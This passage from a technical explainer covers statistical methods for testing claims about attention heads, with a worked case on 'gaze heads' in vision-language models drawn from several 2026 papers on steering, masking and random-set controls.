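InternVL-3.5, for example, receives each photograph twice, as a small overview and as enlarged tiles. It named 83.3% of objects correctly. Hiding the object in the tiles lowered this by 6.6 points and hiding it in the overview lowered it by 9.5, but hiding it in both lowered it by 50.1. Schaumlöffel and colleagues read this as a sign that the two views complement rather than duplicate each other. For naming objects, though, the joint loss is about three times the sum of the single losses, as one would expect if each view could largely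 replace the other.

### Removing the constructed head

In the constructed example, the researcher asks the model which noun each of the 400 pronouns refers to, and the model gets 336 right. When the researcher replaces the head's output with its average, the model gets 330 right. These numbers are made up, like the earlier ones.

The net loss of six correct answers is 1.5 percentage points. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many answers changed. If six went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 2 × (1/2)⁶. If 13 went from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, a result at least as uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

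But even a reliable loss might be typical of any head, so the researcher also removes each of the 11 other heads in the layer, one at a time. Two of them cost the model at least six answers. The p-value has the same form as the one for randomised networks, with the other heads in place of the networks:

p = (1 + 2) / (1 + 11) = 3/12 = 0.25

Removing this head therefore does an unremarkable amount of damage for its layer. A single head in a layer of 12 can't pass this test at the usual limit of 0.05, because p is at least 1/12, or about 0.083, even if removing that head does more damage than removing any other.

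The researcher can enlarge the comparison to three layers with 36 heads. For six of the 35 other heads, removal does at least as much damage as removing the constructed head, so p = 7/36, or about 0.19. The smallest possible value is 1/36, or about 0.028, so the test could have given a significant result. But heads in different layers are less alike. If removing heads in one of the added layers generally does more damage, the constructed head will look less important than it is, so the researcher should also report the result for each layer.

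The ablation doesn't support the claim that the model depends on this head in particular. It also doesn't show that the head is unused, because another head may perform the same function. The researcher could remove heads with similar attention patterns together and compare the loss with that from removing random sets of the same number of heads.

Even if removing the head had made the model's answers much worse, that would not have supported the caption. On the 150 sentences in which the nearest noun is wrong, the head attended to the right noun no more often than chance, so it would have been contributing to the answers in some way other than the one the caption describes.

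### Ranked heads against low-ranked heads

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) removed the head that scored highest in its layer on an attention pattern, and compared the loss with that from removing a low-scoring head in the same layer. The layer came from Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model. He left its parameters unchanged and added small trainable parts so that it could control a simulated robot that moves cubes. Beforehand, he had scored each head on 95 English sentences by how strongly it attended from a word to matching words.

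| Head set to zero | Successful attempts out of 30 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 63.3% |
| High-ranked head | 3 | 10.0% |
| Low-ranked head | 14 | 46.7% |

Removing the high-ranked head lowered the score by 53.3 points, and removing the low-ranked one lowered it by 16.7, a ratio of 3.2. In five separately trained versions, the ratio was smaller, averaging 1.82, with a p-value of 0.039.

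One control head is a weak comparison, since it may be unusually unimportant. Bektursun therefore removed each of the layer's 32 heads, one at a time, and the high-ranked head ranked fourth for damage. By the same calculation as for the constructed head, p = 4/32 = 0.125. Across the whole layer, heads that attended more to matching words tended to do less damage when removed, the opposite of what the attention pattern would suggest. Bektursun doesn't claim to have found a mechanism in a single head.

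In another of his experiments, removing one head raised the error on a recall task by 0.097. After he retrained the added parts, removing that head and three others raised the error only from 0.05 to 0.07. The retrained version apparently relied on different heads, so an ablation result may not carry over from one training run to the next.

*Deneb-Vritra* shows that choosing heads to remove by looking for bright squares on the names can miss heads with large effects. Removing the two heads with the largest effects lowered the score for the influence of names by 3.81 and 3.70. The first head put 71.8% of its attention on the relevant name, and the second put 0.0%. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, only four put more than half of their attention on the name, and the other 16 put at most 2.4%. Those 16 may pass on information about the names that earlier layers have already moved to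 other positions.

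## A worked case from 2026: attention heads said to look at what the model describes

Three papers published between June and October 2026 examine one kind of claim about attention heads, first with a heatmap and then with progressively stricter tests. All three study Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model with 1,152 heads (36 layers of 32).

### Gaze heads

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that attend to the part of a picture the model is describing. They used comic strips with six panels in a row, so they always knew which panel the model should be describing. For each strip, they asked the model what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on, each time recording how much attention every head gave to each panel from the last token of the prompt.

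Averaged over 500 strips, this gives each head a grid of 36 numbers, with the panel in the question along one side and the attended panel along the other. A head that follows the question has a bright diagonal, and the gaze score is the average of that diagonal:

gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6

Gandikota and Bau left the attention weights unscaled so that heads which hardly attend to the picture would score low. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads.

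They also plotted these heads' attention while the model described a whole strip. The heatmap looks like a staircase because attention moves to the next panel when the description does. A head whose attention simply moved from left to right over time would produce the same picture, so they asked for a description in reverse order, and the staircase reversed too. This is a good test of the left-to-right explanation, though they showed the result as a heatmap and not as a count.

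To find out whether the heads affect the answer, the researchers added a large amount to the numbers that go into softmax for one chosen panel and subtracted it from those for the other five. They then asked the model for the main event in the strip, and a language model judged which panel the answer described. They tested 500 new strips with each of the six panels as the target in turn, for a total of 3,000 cases.

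| Heads redirected | Answers that matched the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image | 69.0% |
| 100 heads with compact attention to the image | 60.2% |
| 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Gandikota and Bau concluded that the gaze heads are "causally sufficient" to redirect the description. On their project page, they added that the steering effect "is specific to the gaze head set".

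The 83.1% is the best of several results on the same strips. The figure was 76.3% with 75 heads and 79.4% with 125, and it ranged from 64.7% to 83.1% across five wordings of the question. Even the lowest is far above the 14.6% for random heads.

The claim that the effect is specific to gaze heads is weaker. The heads with unusually high attention to the image redirected 69.0% of answers, although only 43 of them are also gaze heads. The figure for random heads depends on the pool they are drawn from, and rose to 38.6% when the pool was all heads with a gaze score below the median. On another model, InternVL3.5-8B, 50 random heads redirected more answers than the top 50 gaze heads (40.7% versus 36.0%), and gaze heads redirected more than random heads only in larger sets.

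### Visual retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a different score and a different test. Their models had to find an object in a photograph from a description and write the coordinates of a box around it. They scored each head by how much attention the answer's tokens gave to the image patches inside the correct box, then set the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads to zero.

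| Model | Boxes correct, all heads intact | 20 random heads removed | 20 visual retrieval heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8% | 77.8% | 5.0% |

With the heads removed, most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers were still valid boxes, but in the wrong place, so the removal had not simply broken the model's ability to write. The heads also mattered for other tasks. On questions about single objects in computer-generated scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 78.2% to 36.9% without them, but only to 76.4% without 20 random heads.

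Park and colleagues tried several versions of their score and found that where they read the attention from mattered most. When they read it from the prompt instead of the answer, removing the top 20 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B still left 51.1% of boxes correct. The difference between the two positions disappeared when they removed 50 heads.

This is strong evidence that the models use these heads, but zeroing a head also removes any information it passes on from the text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mainly shows where visual information comes from, not what the heads do with it.

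### Twelve ways to rank the same heads

One of these papers steered its heads and the other removed them, on different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both kinds of test to the same sets of heads. They first wrote the two scores as one formula:

M = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ A(i, j)

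A(i, j) is the head's attention weight from position i to position j. The sum runs over every i in Q, the positions from which the researcher reads the attention, and every j in T, the image tokens of the target region. Anyone who uses the formula has to make three choices:

- The question can name a place, such as the third panel from the left, or an object, as in "Find the truck."
- Q can be the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the tokens of the answer.
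- The pictures can be strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

Combining these choices gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings. Gandikota and Bau's recipe uses a place, the last token and comics. Park and colleagues preferred an object and the tokens of the answer. For each setting, Kadir and Sonntag took the 100 highest-scoring heads of Qwen3-VL-8B and counted how many stayed in the top 100 when they changed one choice.

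| What changed | Heads shared, out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, two random halves of the same data | | 96 to 99 |
| Pictures | 84 | 78 to 91 |
| Question | 55 | 35 to 79 |
| Position from which attention is read | 49 | 36 to 79 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so the lists from different settings overlap more than chance would produce. But reading the attention from a different position typically replaces half of the list. A researcher who only repeated the ranking on new data would get almost the same heads and might conclude that these are the model's visual heads, when they are the heads that one ranking method selects.

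### Steering the heads and masking them

Kadir and Sonntag distinguish steerability from necessity. A set of heads is steerable if redirecting its attention changes the answer in the intended direction, and necessary if the model does worse when the heads can't get information from the picture. A set can have either property without the other. Redirecting the heads may change the answer even if the model doesn't normally rely on them. It may also have little effect when the model does rely on them, if other heads carry the same information.

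For steerability, they showed the model four photographs in a square and a question with four lettered answers, one for each photograph. They steered the heads towards the photograph with the right answer, then towards one with a wrong answer:

steering score = P(right answer, steered to the right photo) − P(right answer, steered to a wrong photo)

If these probabilities were 0.60 and 0.45, the score would be 0.15. Reading the probability of a letter also makes a language model judge unnecessary.

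To test whether the heads were necessary, they stopped the heads from attending to the picture but still let them attend to text. The masking score is the drop in the probability of the right answer when the photograph shows the object in question, minus the drop when the photograph is unrelated. The second drop averaged about zero, so in practice the score is just the first drop.

They compared each set with random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. The table gives the scores for six of the 12 settings.

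| Question, position and pictures | Steering score | Average of random sets | Masking score | Average of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place, last token, comics (the gaze-head recipe) | −0.003 | −0.039 | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Place, last token, photographs | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Object, last token, comics | −0.303 | 0.303 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Object, answer, photographs | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
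| Object, question words, comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| Object, question words, photographs | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 | −0.001 |

### Which heads the model needs

The two sets in the last rows had masking scores of 0.116 and 0.126, higher than the scores of all 250 random sets that Kadir and Sonntag drew for each. The random scores had a standard deviation of only 0.007. Masking either set lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model relies on these heads but can usually answer correctly without them.

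Blocking any heads that matter for the model's general functioning could also cause such a loss, so Kadir and Sonntag masked the picture from other sets of heads where this was likely to do general damage, including attention sinks, three whole layers and 400 random heads. None scored above 0.025. The 100 heads that attend most to the picture scored −0.002, so someone who chose heads by the overall brightness of their heatmaps would have picked a set that the model doesn't need for this task.

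The effect also depended on where the mask was applied. Blocking the object-and-question-words set from photographs only at the question and the options gave a score of 0.140, while blocking it only at the last token gave 0.000. Presumably the information about the picture had already reached the question's words, and the last token could get it from there. That would explain why none of the sets found from the last token, including those found with the gaze-head recipe, had a clear effect.

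But the model had to give only one letter in this test. Gandikota and Bau's staircase concerns descriptions several sentences long, and the masking result doesn't rule out that the model may need new information from the picture as it writes them. The form of the answer may also explain why reading attention from the answer worked best in Park and colleagues' tests, where the models had to write coordinates, but not in this one.

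In a further test, Kadir and Sonntag hid one of four photographs from the heads and compared the effect of hiding the relevant photograph with the effect of hiding another. The largest possible score was 0.716. The two strongest sets scored 0.381 and 0.333, while the gaze-head recipe scored 0.004 with comics and 0.001 with photographs. Those last two scores still exceeded the scores of all 100 of their random sets, because the random scores hardly varied. The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.010) but far too small to matter.

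### Why one random set is not a control

None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than random sets from the same layers (p-values ranged from 0.14 to 1). The set from objects, question words and comics came closest, with a score of 0.173 against a random average of −0.086, but two of its 20 random sets did at least as well.

Across all 12 settings, the scores of single random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. Suppose a researcher compares a chosen set of heads that scores 0.15 with one random set. The chosen heads would seem to have a large and specific effect if the random set scored −0.34, but much worse than random if it scored 0.84. With only one random set, the researcher can't tell whether its score is unusually low or high.

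Testing on 3,000 cases gives a precise score for Gandikota and Bau's random set, but it doesn't show how much another random set's score would differ. By the formula used for randomised networks, the lowest possible p is 1/2 with one random set and 0.048 with 20. Even 0.048 is not low enough after a correction for 12 settings, so Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for their two strongest sets.

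According to Kadir and Sonntag, both earlier papers relied on a single random set for their main comparison. This matters less for Park and colleagues, because random sets vary much less under masking, and losses of 70 points or more are hard to attribute to an unlucky draw.

Kadir and Sonntag's steering results don't refute the 83.1% either, because they come from a different task. In the comic experiment, Gandikota and Bau also tried random sets of eight sizes, from 5 to 200 heads, and these redirected between 6.6% and 15.3% of answers. This suggests random sets vary less on that task, though the scoring may contribute, because an answer almost identical to the unsteered one counted as a miss and random heads that changed nothing therefore scored zero. Steering the same comics with many random sets of 100 heads, matched by layer, would settle the question.

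### How hard to steer

The steering strength may have hidden a real difference. Kadir and Sonntag used the default from Gandikota and Bau's code, which adds 10,000 to the score of every token in the target region before softmax and subtracts 10,000 from the score of every other image token. The scores for text don't change, but because a head's weights add up to 1, the target region then gets all the attention that normally goes to text.

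Suppose one head gives 5% of its attention to a picture and another gives 20%, each spread evenly over four photographs. A strength of 3 multiplies the target photograph's share by e³, or about 20, before the weights are rescaled. The table shows its share after rescaling.

| Attention to the whole picture | Target, no steering | Target, strength 3 | Target, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.25% | 21% | 99.7% |
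| 20% | 5% | 55% | 99.9% |

At a strength of 10 or more, both heads attend almost only to the target. The random sets in the study put about 5% of their attention on the picture on average, so strong steering forces them into a state they probably never reached in training. This makes their erratic scores less surprising.

Kadir and Sonntag ran a pilot with weaker steering on four settings. At a strength of 3, the two sets that the model needed most scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The gaze-head recipe with comics scored 0.308, against an average of −0.134 for its random sets. All three scored higher than all of their random sets, but each setting had only five random sets, so p could not be lower than 1/6.

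The pilot also matched the random sets only by layer. The chosen heads normally give the picture three to six times as much attention as random ones, and the table shows that weak steering moves heads with more attention to the picture further. Part of the chosen heads' lead could come from attending more to pictures in general. Random sets that also match the chosen heads' attention to the picture would test this. At full strength, four of the 12 chosen sets beat all 20 of these random sets, but not by enough to hold up after correcting for the number of settings.

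Gandikota and Bau's own test of steering strength doesn't help much here, because they tried 1, 10 and higher values but skipped the range where the pilot found the clearest separation.

### Which claims the evidence supports

A caption such as "these heads look at what the model describes" can again mean four things.

| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The gaze heads' attention follows the panel named in the question | Supported, but other recipes select many different heads |
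| Encoding | A plot in *Gaze Heads* shows activations grouped by the panel in the question | Weak, because the prompts themselves differ and there is no probe |
| Use | Masking results for visual retrieval heads and for the object-and-question-words sets | Supported for those heads, but not for the gaze-head recipe on questions about photographs |
| Concept | Gaze heads follow a reversed description, and steering them changes which panel the model describes | Promising for comics, but not shown to be specific to these heads |

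Steering is only indirect evidence of use, because a set of heads can be steerable without being necessary.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (November 2026) supports a narrower version of the concept claim. It divides a task with picture panels into steps and identifies the heads for each step. Of the 32 heads for reading a panel, 23 are among Gandikota and Bau's top 100, compared with about three expected by chance. But that top 100 includes only four of the 16 heads that relay information and none of the 16 that choose the language of the answer. The paper concludes that the published gaze heads carry out one step, and that attention to the described region doesn't reveal the heads for the other steps.

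### What to report

Kadir and Sonntag want any claim to have found a model's visual heads to name the question, the position and the pictures behind the ranking. They make four further recommendations:

1. Compare each set of heads with many random sets, matched by layer and by attention to the image, and report where it falls among them.
2. When claiming that a model needs certain heads, run the same test on sets chosen to cause general damage.
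3. Check converted test questions for leaks. On one set of maths questions, the model was right 85% of the time with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one, so masking the picture there would reveal little.
4. Repeat the test with different numbers of heads.

They did not always follow the first recommendation. The 12 settings come from one main model. The strongest masking result held up on two other models with 20 random sets each, but the comparisons on five further models used one random set per set of heads. So did the comparisons on a collection of 14 pointing tasks. When three tasks with suspected leaks were left out, random heads reached 73% of the steering score of heads chosen with the gaze-head question and position.
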